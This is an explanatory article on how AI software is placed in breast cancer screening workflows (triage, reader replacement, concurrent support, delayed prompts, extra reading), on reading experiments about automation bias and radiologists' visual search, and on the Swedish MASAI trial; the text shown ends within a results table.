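# How AI's place in the breast screening workflow changes what radiologists examine, whom they recall and who is responsible

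## How screening mammograms are read and where AI can be added

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women without symptoms to find cancers while they are small. Many European countries have public programmes that invite every woman within an age range, which is 50 to 69 in Germany, 40 to 74 in Sweden and 50 to 71 in the United Kingdom. The people who examine ("read") the X-ray images, called mammograms, are mostly radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical imaging. European programmes typically use double reading, in which two readers assess the same exam, usually without seeing each other's judgement. This requires a lot of radiologists, and many countries are short of them.

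In breast screening, artificial intelligence (AI) is software trained on large collections of past mammograms to estimate how likely a new one is to show cancer. Some clinics in Hungary and the screening programme of the Danish capital region already use it (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Programmes have added it at different points in the reading process, and its effect on a radiologist's work depends heavily on which point they choose.

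### One exam, from image to diagnosis

A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The woman goes home, and the images are added to a worklist.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how screening exams are read in Germany. Two radiologists read each exam independently. If neither finds anything suspicious, the result is normal and the process ends. If at least one flags the exam as suspicious enough to discuss further, both readers meet with a head radiologist for a consensus discussion. They either clear the woman or recall her, which means inviting her back for further tests such as ultrasound or extra mammographic views. If the finding still looks suspicious after those tests, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy),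 and a pathologist determines whether it is cancerous.

Other programmes vary the steps. At one Stockholm hospital, two radiologists hold the consensus discussion, and they need not be the two who first read the exam (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's judgement (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The programme in Córdoba, Spain, has no consensus discussion, and one reader's decision is enough to recall a woman (*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*). Elsewhere a third reader settles disagreements, a step known as arbitration. When AI is added, these local rules determine who can overrule a flag.

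Double reading finds slightly more cancers than single reading. Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis that found a difference of 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Based on moderate-certainty evidence, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree.

### A thousand women

In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists read the mammograms of 201,079 women without AI. Per 1,000 women, 109 exams went to a consensus discussion, 38 women came back for further tests, doctors recommended a biopsy for 10, and 6 had cancer. The 891 women whose exams did not go to consensus got a normal result from the first two readings, so at least 1,782 of the 2,000 first readings were normal. A radiologist in this programme reads roughly 170 exams for every cancer that screening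 finds.

The measures that programmes use to judge their performance can be calculated for the same thousand women. The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found by screening per 1,000 women screened, is 6. The recall rate, the share of screened women whom the programme calls back, is 3.8%. The positive predictive value (PPV) of recall, the share of recalled women who have breast cancer, is 6 out of 38, or about 16%. The other 32 recalled women are false positives, who went through the tests and the worry but had no cancer.

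These figures exclude the cancers that everybody missed. Some of those appear later as interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) define in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two rounds, or within two years of the last one. In the part of their Swedish trial that used no AI, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Programmes use interval cancers to estimate sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening catches. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening does not recall. Interval cancers take years to collect, so most studies of AI report detection rates first. A higher detection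 rate is not always an improvement, because some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman, and treating those is a harm of screening.

Recall rates vary widely between programmes. In southwest Sweden, double reading without AI led to 19 recalls and found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so about one recalled woman in four had cancer (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Córdoba had 54 recalls and just under 6 cancers per 1,000 before AI, or about one cancer for every nine recalls (table in Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). De Vries and colleagues report 45 recalls and almost 10 cancers per 1,000 in the region around Aberdeen, Scotland. These figures can't be used to rank the programmes, because British women wait three years between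 exams, which gives cancers longer to grow, and Córdoba lets either reader recall a woman, which raises its recall rate.

An increase of half a percentage point in the recall rate is large compared with these numbers. It means 5 more women recalled per 1,000 screened, nearly as many as the cancers the German programme finds. If the number of cancers found stays the same, all five extra recalls are false positives.

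### The first attempt: computer-aided detection

The same half-point difference in recall rate counted against an earlier generation of software. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious spots on the image and left the rest to the reader, in the hope that one reader with CAD could do the work of two. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the main British test, the CADET II trial, which enrolled 31,057 women at three centres in England. For most of them, the centres read the films both ways, once with two readers and once with a single reader and CAD. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. (The totals imply that each method found nearly 30 cancers that the other missed.) But CAD raised the recall rate from 3.4% to 3.9% and lowered PPV from 21.1% to 18.0%. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011)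 compared the costs in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* Dropping the second reader saved £1,176 per 1,000 women, but the additional recalls cost about £764 in a typical unit, and with equipment and training included, CAD cost between £227 and £590 more than double reading. When they wrote, the British programme had not adopted single reading with CAD.

Since then, digital images have replaced film, and the software now learns from examples, whereas older programs mostly looked for features that engineers had specified. Lång and colleagues report that the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical used more than 200,000 exams to develop and test Transpara, the system in several of the European studies. They also cite retrospective studies in which AI was at least as accurate as breast radiologists. Current systems also score the exam as a whole. A screening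 program can use this score to decide who reads the exam, or whether anyone does, while a mark is useful only once someone looks at it.

### Where AI can go

Most current systems produce both a score for the exam and marks on suspicious areas. Transpara, for example, scores exams from 1 to 10, and its maker calibrated it so that about a tenth of exams get each score. Somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging an exam. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and the choice affects every arrangement described below.

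In **triage**, AI scores each exam first, and the score determines how many radiologists read it. In the mildest form, every exam has at least one human reader and only high-scoring exams get two. The Swedish MASAI trial worked this way, with AI marks added for the higher-scoring exams. Sossavi and colleagues also describe stronger forms. In one, the software clears the lowest-scoring exams and no human reads them. In another, it also recalls the highest-scoring women by itself. Their review's studies of these stronger forms were all simulations on exams that radiologists had already read. The share of exams removed from human reading ranged from 20% to 70%.

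With **reader replacement**, AI is one of the two independent readers and a radiologist is the other. The radiologist reads the exam without seeing the AI result, and if either flags it, the exam goes to a consensus discussion between humans. The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm tested reader replacement.

With **concurrent support**, the radiologist sees AI scores or marks while reading and can ignore them. Of the ways to add AI, this is the most similar to the old computer-aided detection (CAD). Córdoba introduced it for both readers in March 2021.

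With a **delayed prompt**, the radiologist first reads the exam without AI. An alert marking the suspicious area appears only if the radiologist judges the exam normal but AI finds it highly suspicious. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the suggestion. The German PRAIM study used this method, under the name "safety net", together with a "normal" label that AI attached to unsuspicious exams in the worklist.

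Finally, a programme can keep double reading as it is and add an **extra reading** after both radiologists have finished. The extra reading covers AI-only flags, which are exams that AI marks as suspicious but neither radiologist did. In Hungary, an additional arbitrator reviews these exams, as *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* describes. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) sent them to the ordinary consensus discussion at a German screening unit, and the number of exams for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264 among 15,356 women. Unlike the other arrangements described here, extra reading can only add to radiologists' work, unless a programme combines it with one that removes readings.

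| Place of AI | What the radiologist sees | When | Exams that lose a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, all exams read | The score, or a worklist sorted by it | Before reading | Lower-scoring exams lose the second reader |
| Triage, some exams unread | Only the exams that AI passes on | Before reading | The lowest-scoring exams lose both readers; in some designs the highest-scoring ones do too |
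| Reader replacement | The images alone, then AI scores and marks at consensus | After the first reading | All lose the second reader; flagged exams still get a human discussion |
| Concurrent support | Scores or marks on the images | During reading | None, if the programme keeps double reading (CADET II did not) |
| Delayed prompt | An alert and a marked area | After a judgement of "normal" | None |
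| Extra reading | An AI-only flag and the marked area | After both readers have finished | None |

Official advice follows the last column fairly closely. The European Commission's guidelines suggest double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and suggest that programmes not use single reading with AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. Italy has gone further. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports a new national recommendation that does not require two radiologists to analyse every mammogram. The European Society of Breast Imaging regards AI as an optional aid that radiologists may always overrule. In its recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*), the society accepts that AI could partly replace one of two readers but says the best way to introduce it is unknown.

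### How each place could sway the reader

People also tend to read mammograms differently when software is involved, in three important ways that a table of who reads what does not show.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when it is wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, distinguish two kinds. The first is a general pull towards the software's balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so that a cautious system makes readers more cautious. They think a screening programme might benefit from this, since it would make radiologists' readings more alike. The second is over-reliance, where the reader makes a mistake because the software made it, and they see no benefit in that.

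Under-reliance is the opposite tendency, to discount an automated suggestion when it is right. It is harder to observe in practice because when a radiologist dismisses an AI flag, the woman does not have a biopsy, and it may become clear whether the software was right only if she later develops an interval cancer.

The prevalence effect, which can occur without AI, is the change in how readily people report a target when it becomes more or less common in what they are shown. In a laboratory search task described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the same effect in radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms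 with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of an American hospital, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single session. The group missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, and the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the session. False alarms rose from 20% in ordinary work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference in missed cancers, because a laboratory session differs from a working day in other ways too. Still, the pattern fits what psychologists call a criterion shift, in which people become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target, and quicker to stop looking, when targets are rare.

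Triage deliberately changes how common cancer is in each list of exams. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the top tenth of Transpara scores contained 87 to 90% of the cancers that screening had found. At that rate, if 1,000 women had 6 cancers, the high-risk list would have 100 exams and about 5 cancers, or one in twenty. The other list would have 900 exams and fewer than one cancer, and in the mild form of triage a radiologist reads this list alone. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers to flag exams more often on the first list and less often on the second. How much less often is a guess, because the experiments above did not test prevalence below about 1%. The harm is limited, though, because the second list has few cancers to miss. If readers can also see the score, automation bias adds to the effect, because a "low risk" label suggests that the exam is normal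 and is sometimes wrong.

Automation bias seems most likely with concurrent support, because radiologists see the AI's advice before they reach a decision. A wrong mark can lead to a needless recall, and a missing mark can falsely reassure the radiologist. Marks may also draw attention away from the rest of the image. If most marks are false alarms, radiologists may learn to dismiss them and rely on the AI too little.

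When AI replaces a reader, the radiologist doesn't see the AI result during the first reading, and so can't wrongly follow or wrongly dismiss it. Radiologists can make both errors later, in the consensus discussion, where Dembrower and colleagues gave them the AI scores and marks. If only the AI flagged a mammogram, no radiologist in that discussion has already flagged it and can argue for it.

A delayed prompt also protects the radiologist's first judgement, but acting on it means reversing a decision just made. Radiologists therefore seem more likely to rely on the prompt too little than too much. Over time, though, they may get used to the prompt and be less careful on the first read, trusting it to catch what they miss.

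In extra reading, reviewers must overrule two colleagues to recall a woman, which again favours under-reliance on AI. The prevalence effect may also contribute. In the Aberdeen study, AI flagged 1,345 exams that double reading had not recalled. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Those 11 are 0.8% of the flagged exams, slightly less than the 1% that ordinary double reading found among all the women in the study. Although AI had selected these exams as suspicious, known cancers were rare among them because the first two readers had already caught most of the cancers. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how many cancers the reviewers missed.

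## Reading experiments: where radiologists look and when they follow wrong advice

In a reading experiment, radiologists read old exams with and without AI, and their answers don't affect any patient's care. The researchers already know the outcome of each exam, so they can tell straight away whether a radiologist was right to dismiss an AI mark, which isn't possible in a screening programme. They can also choose how often the AI is wrong. Most of these experiments have tested concurrent support.

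### Where radiologists look

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammography exams, half of them from women with breast cancer. A camera in front of the screen recorded each fixation, a spot where the gaze came to rest. Every radiologist read all the exams without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with the AI software Transpara. The software's risk category (low, intermediate, medium-high or very high) appeared as soon as the exam opened, but its marks on suspicious areas appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button. For each exam, the radiologist moved a slider from "normal" towards "malignant" and decided whether to recall the woman.

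The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Suppose we recalled every woman whose slider position was above some threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women recalled, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen exam with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen exam without, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it measures how well readers tell the two groups apart, not how readily they recall women.

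With AI, the average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The 75 cancers and 75 healthy exams form 5,625 pairs, and the average reader rated the healthy exam as more suspicious in about 390 of them without AI and about 170 with it. For recall decisions, sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could be due to chance. The software alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help, so they must have discounted some good advice.

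The researchers measured how much of the breast a reader examined by drawing a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each fixation and adding up the area. With AI, coverage fell from 11.1% of the breast to 9.5%, while the time spent looking at the area around a cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time barely changed (29.4 seconds without AI, 30.8 with it), but radiologists spent 20 seconds instead of 25 on exams that the AI rated low risk, and 47 instead of 37 on those it rated medium-high. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the readers and high scores prompted a second look.

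Radiologists did not look at the cancers any sooner with AI. They first looked at a lesion after 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 seconds with it, which is no real difference. The researchers think radiologists began with their usual search and clicked to see the AI's marks later. Their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they clicked and 4.7% afterwards. Some of that drop would probably happen with any second look, because they had just searched the whole breast.

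*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the full experiment, also sorts the missed cancers by whether and how long the reader looked at the lesion. In a search error, the reader never looked at it. In a recognition error, the reader looked for a second or less, and in a decision error for longer, but still did not recall the woman. The 12 readers missed 165 cancers in 900 readings without AI and 115 with it. Calculated from the shares in the thesis, search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors only from about 94 to 81. The mix of errors did not change significantly, so this pattern is tentative. It is plausible, though, because a mark can draw the reader's eye to a lesion, but the reader still has to judge whether the lesion matters.

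Individual radiologists' results varied less with AI. Sensitivity ranged from 65% to 91% without AI and from 80% to 93% with it, while specificity ranged from 76% to 99% without AI and from 83% to 97% with it. The radiologist who had recalled the most healthy women recalled far fewer with AI, and the one who had missed the most cancers caught many more. This looks like the pull that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe towards the software's own balance between detecting cancers and avoiding false recalls, although extreme results tend to move back towards the middle on any second reading.

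### When the AI is wrong

The Dutch readers received very little bad advice. Transpara rated none of the 75 cancers as low risk and none of the healthy exams as very high risk. It rated four cancers as only intermediate risk, and the radiologists did slightly worse on those with AI, recalling the woman in 19 of 48 readings, compared with 22 without it. One of these cancers was in a 50-year-old woman with an ill-defined mass in her left breast. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, and four did with it. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but other researchers have supplied wrong advice on purpose.

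In the best-known experiment on whether radiologists follow wrong AI advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each exam and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

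The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, not with reading alone, so the gap includes the help readers got from correct suggestions, though people often cite these figures as the harm done by wrong advice. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, a third of the gap would come from that help. The readers also had to choose the exact category. Someone who chose 4 when the answer was 5 was marked wrong, though the Dutch programme would recall the woman either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. The finding that experience reduces the effect without removing it is more likely to carry over to practice than the percentages are.

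Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers with a real product, made by the Korean company Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 exams without AI and read them again six weeks later with AI. The researchers deliberately included many exams that the software got wrong. The software missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy exams. It correctly marked 26 cancers and left only six healthy exams unmarked.

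As automation bias predicts, the median reader's sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% (about 10 cancers) to 39% (between 5 and 6).

The false alarms are more puzzling because specificity on these exams rose, from 21% to 39%. If readers had simply followed the AI, false marks should have led them to recall more healthy women. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full study by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says the researchers think readers may dismiss false marks. That would explain why the marks did no harm, but not why readers did better with them than without any marks.

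One possible explanation is that the marks reassured readers. The software displayed every area that scored at least 10 out of 100, with its score. AuntMinnie shows a healthy exam with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman without AI, but only two did with it. The study counts this exam as a false alarm, but a reader who was already worried about the area could reasonably take a score of 35 to mean it was probably harmless. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who used software from the same company, counted only scores of 40 or more as a flag. The remedies for automation bias that Dratsch proposed in an RSNA press release include showing the probability behind each output, which may have worked here for the healthy women.

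The other explanation is that readers may have become less willing to recall anyone the second time they read the exams, which was always the reading with AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and both changes occurred. A group that read the exams twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. Without AI, the median reader recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women, a specificity of 21%, which suggests that readers had a lot of room to recall fewer women. No screening programme has a recall rate close to that. Part of the reason for the high rate is that exams the software misreads are often hard for people too.

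So the drop in sensitivity is probably partly automation bias and partly something else, and the experiment can't separate them. The researchers advise manufacturers to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers without adding marks. They want to limit marks because exams with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for exams with none. Lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also produces more marks, so achieving both aims requires more accurate software.

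### When half of the exams show cancer

A more basic problem with the experiments so far is that cancer was much more common in them than in screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has it. Researchers use sets enriched with cancers because each radiologist would otherwise have to read thousands of exams to see a few dozen. But because of the prevalence effect, readers are likely to flag more exams in an enriched set than in ordinary work.

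Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with modern AI. They took 758 exams from the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, and looked up what the original radiologists had decided. Three other radiologists then double-read all the exams and held consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The table gives the results before consensus.

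| Who read the exams | Exams flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 34% | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 59% | 84% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 46% | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 36% | 69% | 96% |

The exams are the same in every row. Nobody told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but the researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common it was and unconsciously lowered their threshold for flagging. Other differences may also have contributed. The original radiologists were different people, could see each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms, and knew that a flag could lead to a real recall.

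Adding AI then moved the readers' decisions back towards those of ordinary screening. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in a normal screening population, so it flagged cases far less readily than these readers had come to. After seeing its advice, the readers withdrew 168 flags and added only six. About two-thirds of the withdrawn flags were false alarms, and the rest were on cancers. After the consensus discussions, the radiologists using AI had missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it.

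The AI mostly changed readers' minds when they were already unsure. Nearly all of the flags they withdrew were on exams they had placed in the middle category of suspicion. They rarely withdrew a flag when they had rated the exam as more suspicious or when it showed several signs of cancer. They did so more often when the signs were subtle, such as architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape but no mass is visible.

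The apparent effect of AI in this experiment depends on the baseline. With AI, the radiologists were more cautious about flagging women than in the unaided laboratory session, but less cautious than radiologists were in real screening, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Most reading experiments compare AI-assisted readings only with unaided laboratory readings. AI did raise specificity from 67% to 85%, but much of that gain corrected excess flagging that the laboratory setting had caused. In a programme where 8 of every 1,000 women had cancer, the unaided laboratory specificity of 67% would mean flagging about 330 healthy women for every 1,000 screened, compared with about 40 at the real-screening specificity of 96%.

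For this reason, enriched experiments are a poor guide to recall rates. They are better at showing whether readers can tell cancers from healthy exams, because in principle a general change in willingness to flag doesn't change the AUC. The increase in AUC from 0.93 to 0.97 in the Dutch experiment is therefore more informative than its recall decisions. The results of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also make the British false alarms less surprising. In both experiments, readers who had been flagging very freely flagged less once they had Lunit's software, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers. But the AI session came second in both experiments, so repetition could have contributed to both results.

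### When the advice appears

If radiologists are swayed by seeing the AI's opinion too early, showing it later should help. In an experiment in the same thesis, Gommers had nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 exams without AI, with AI marks on request, and with all marks visible from the start. Unlike in the experiments above, the order of the sessions was random. Half of the exams showed cancer. Gommers deliberately included many exams that Transpara had scored wrongly, and 48 of the 150 were either cancers with a low score or healthy exams with a raised one.

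On the other 102 exams, AI raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97, whether or not the radiologists had to ask for the marks. On the 48 that the software got wrong, the AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks from the start. Even the unaided AUC was below 0.5 because these cancers looked harmless and these healthy breasts looked suspicious, so readers tended to rate the healthy breasts as more suspicious than the cancers. The two ways of showing the marks did not differ significantly. Because the order was random, this is the best evidence here that wrong advice makes good readers less accurate.

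The experiment is weaker evidence that timing doesn't matter. In both AI conditions, the software's overall risk category appeared as soon as the exam opened, so readers in the on-request condition already knew whether the AI had rated the exam as suspicious and only had to click to see where. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to request the marks, and three said they would have liked everything hidden until they asked. Nobody has yet tested that option against showing the risk category at the start.

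When the marks appear may still affect how readers search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, with boxes around suspected lung nodules visible during the reading. The boxes made reading slower. An earlier version, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), describes the pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly". The mammography readers who had to click to see the marks did not find lesions any faster. Three radiologists reading chest X-rays are weak evidence about mammography, but it makes sense that a mark can speed up the search only if it is visible when the search begins.

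A stricter approach is to make radiologists commit to an answer before they see any advice. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested this in a 2026 experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 exams, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. Readers followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when the advice came first, and switched to it in 61 of 180 (34%) when it came after their own reading.

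Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice seems to have given almost no protection. The true difference may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because a reader who sees the advice first and agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone, whereas a reader who switches has clearly changed their mind. The researchers still recommend that readers make an unaided first reading and write down the result. Their numbers give little reason to expect that the first reading itself would reduce errors, but the written record would at least show when the AI had changed someone's mind.

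Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software, seemed to help more. With them, readers followed wrong advice about 17% of the time in both conditions. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the heatmap session always came last, after the readers had spent a session with the same faulty advice.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiologists in training why they revised their first judgements after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the usual reason was trust in the AI. Showing AI output after a first judgement can therefore lead radiologists to re-examine the image, as intended, or make them more confident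 without another look.

None of these experiments reproduces the delayed prompt used in Germany. A radiologist who rarely sees a prompt may treat it differently from one who sees advice on every exam.

### Is looking at less of the breast efficient or careless?

Gommers and colleagues interpret the fall in coverage from 11.1% to 9.5% as a more efficient search, and point out that experienced radiologists also look at less of the image and find more. They acknowledge that looking at less of the image could lead readers to miss cancers the AI has not marked.

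The results for individual readers suggest that coverage itself matters little. Without AI, readers covered between 7% and 18% of the breast, and one of those who covered least, at 7.3%, had the highest AUC. Ten of the 12 covered less with AI, but those whose coverage fell most did not gain or lose more accuracy than the others. The radiologist who improved most, from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97, covered slightly more of the breast with AI. A sample of 12 readers can't rule out a modest effect, but the results do mean that searching a smaller area is not in itself a sign of careless reading.

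The evidence for neglect comes mainly from the British experiment. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers missed lesions because they searched less hard when the AI failed to mark the right area. This may explain some of the misses, but the difference is about one fixation in a 30-second reading, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Unless the missing fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer, most of the harm must have another cause. I think readers most likely looked at the cancer, saw that the AI had not marked it, and dismissed it. Decision errors were already the most common kind in the Dutch experiment, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that readers deferred to the AI mostly when they were unsure.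 The eye-tracking recordings from the timing experiment could test this explanation, but Gommers has not yet analysed them.

People can fail to see things when their attention is elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every abnormality in an image. That would help only with abnormalities the software can detect, and a reader looking for the others would also have the marks to attend to.

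Whether a narrower search is worth it therefore depends mostly on how often the AI misses a cancer that the radiologist would have found. We can't estimate this rate from the experiments, because the researchers chose or created most of the errors.

| Experiment | Radiologists | Exams | Exams with wrong AI advice | When they read without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | 12 | 150 | Few; no cancer rated low risk | First |
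| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 50 | 12 (24%) | Never |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3 | 758 | 133 (18%) | First |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 60 | 28 (47%) | First |
| Gommers, timing experiment | 9 | 150 | 48 (32%) | Random order |
| Pesapane and colleagues, in AuntMinnieEurope | 6 | 200 | At least 60 (30%) | First |

A rough calculation suggests how AI's benefits and harms might compare in real screening. Suppose screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and the AI gives 88% of them a high score, in line with the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite. About 5.3 of the cancers would then have a high score and 0.7 would not. In the Dutch experiment, AI raised sensitivity by about 6 percentage points on cancers it rated very high risk. In the British one, it lowered sensitivity by 32 points on cancers it missed. If both figures held in practice, a single reader using AI would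 find about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women in the first group and miss about 0.2 more in the second. The loss would exceed the gain if the AI missed more than about one in six of these cancers.

I don't put much weight on the exact numbers. They combine two products and two laboratory settings, the British figure probably overstates the effect of the AI, and a second reader would offset some of the losses. But the loss could also be larger in practice, because readers in these experiments saw wrong advice often enough to become suspicious of it, while a radiologist whose software has been right for months has much less reason to check. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers might then overlook a change in the software's performance after an update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of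 exams from its own population.

As another safeguard, Gommers suggests showing the AI's result only when the software's confidence is high. This would spare readers the advice most likely to mislead them, but it would not help when the software rates a cancer as normal with high confidence.

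## A randomised trial of triage with concurrent support: MASAI in Sweden

Reading experiments last only a few sessions. Researchers at Lund University ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, to find out how AI changes screening over months of ordinary work. The trial used AI for both triage and concurrent support. In 2023 Lång and colleagues reported on safety, in 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported on the cancers found, and in 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported on interval cancers.

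### From the image to the worklist

The trial took place within the ordinary screening programme at four sites in southwest Sweden. Women could opt out, and 172 of 106,106 did. After the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the exam to the AI group or to a control group with standard double reading. The woman and the radiographer did not know which group the exam was in, but the radiologists did, because they could see whether it came with AI output.

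The same 16 radiologists, all at one unit in Malmö, read the exams from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die, then read control exams on a 1, 2 or 3 and read with AI on a 4, 5 or 6. If separate teams had read the two groups, a difference in results might only have reflected which team was better.

In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 1 to 9 went onto a list for one reader, and exams that scored 10 went onto a list for the region's usual double reading. The 0.7% of exams that the software failed to score also got double reading. Because 7.2% of exams scored 10, fewer than the 10% that the scale was meant to produce, about 92% of exams had one reader instead of two.

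The score appeared on the worklist and beside the images, so radiologists knew it before they began to read. The marks were available only for exams that scored 8, 9 or 10, and only for areas that scored above 42 on a separate scale from 1 to 98. Lång and colleagues limited the marks because they worried about disturbing the reading and causing needless recalls. Radiologists were told to examine the images first and switch the marks on at the end.

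Readers were also instructed to recall women whose exams were in the most suspicious 1% or so, labelled "10H" on the worklist, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A reader who was unsure about any exam in either group could ask for a consensus discussion between two radiologists.

### Alone with the low scores, in pairs with the high ones

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, with separate rows for 10H exams and other exams that scored 10.

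| AI score | Exams | Readers | Marks | Women recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | 30,464 | One | No | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8–9 (intermediate risk) | 6,351 | One | Yes | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, without the 10H label | 2,385 | Two | Yes | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
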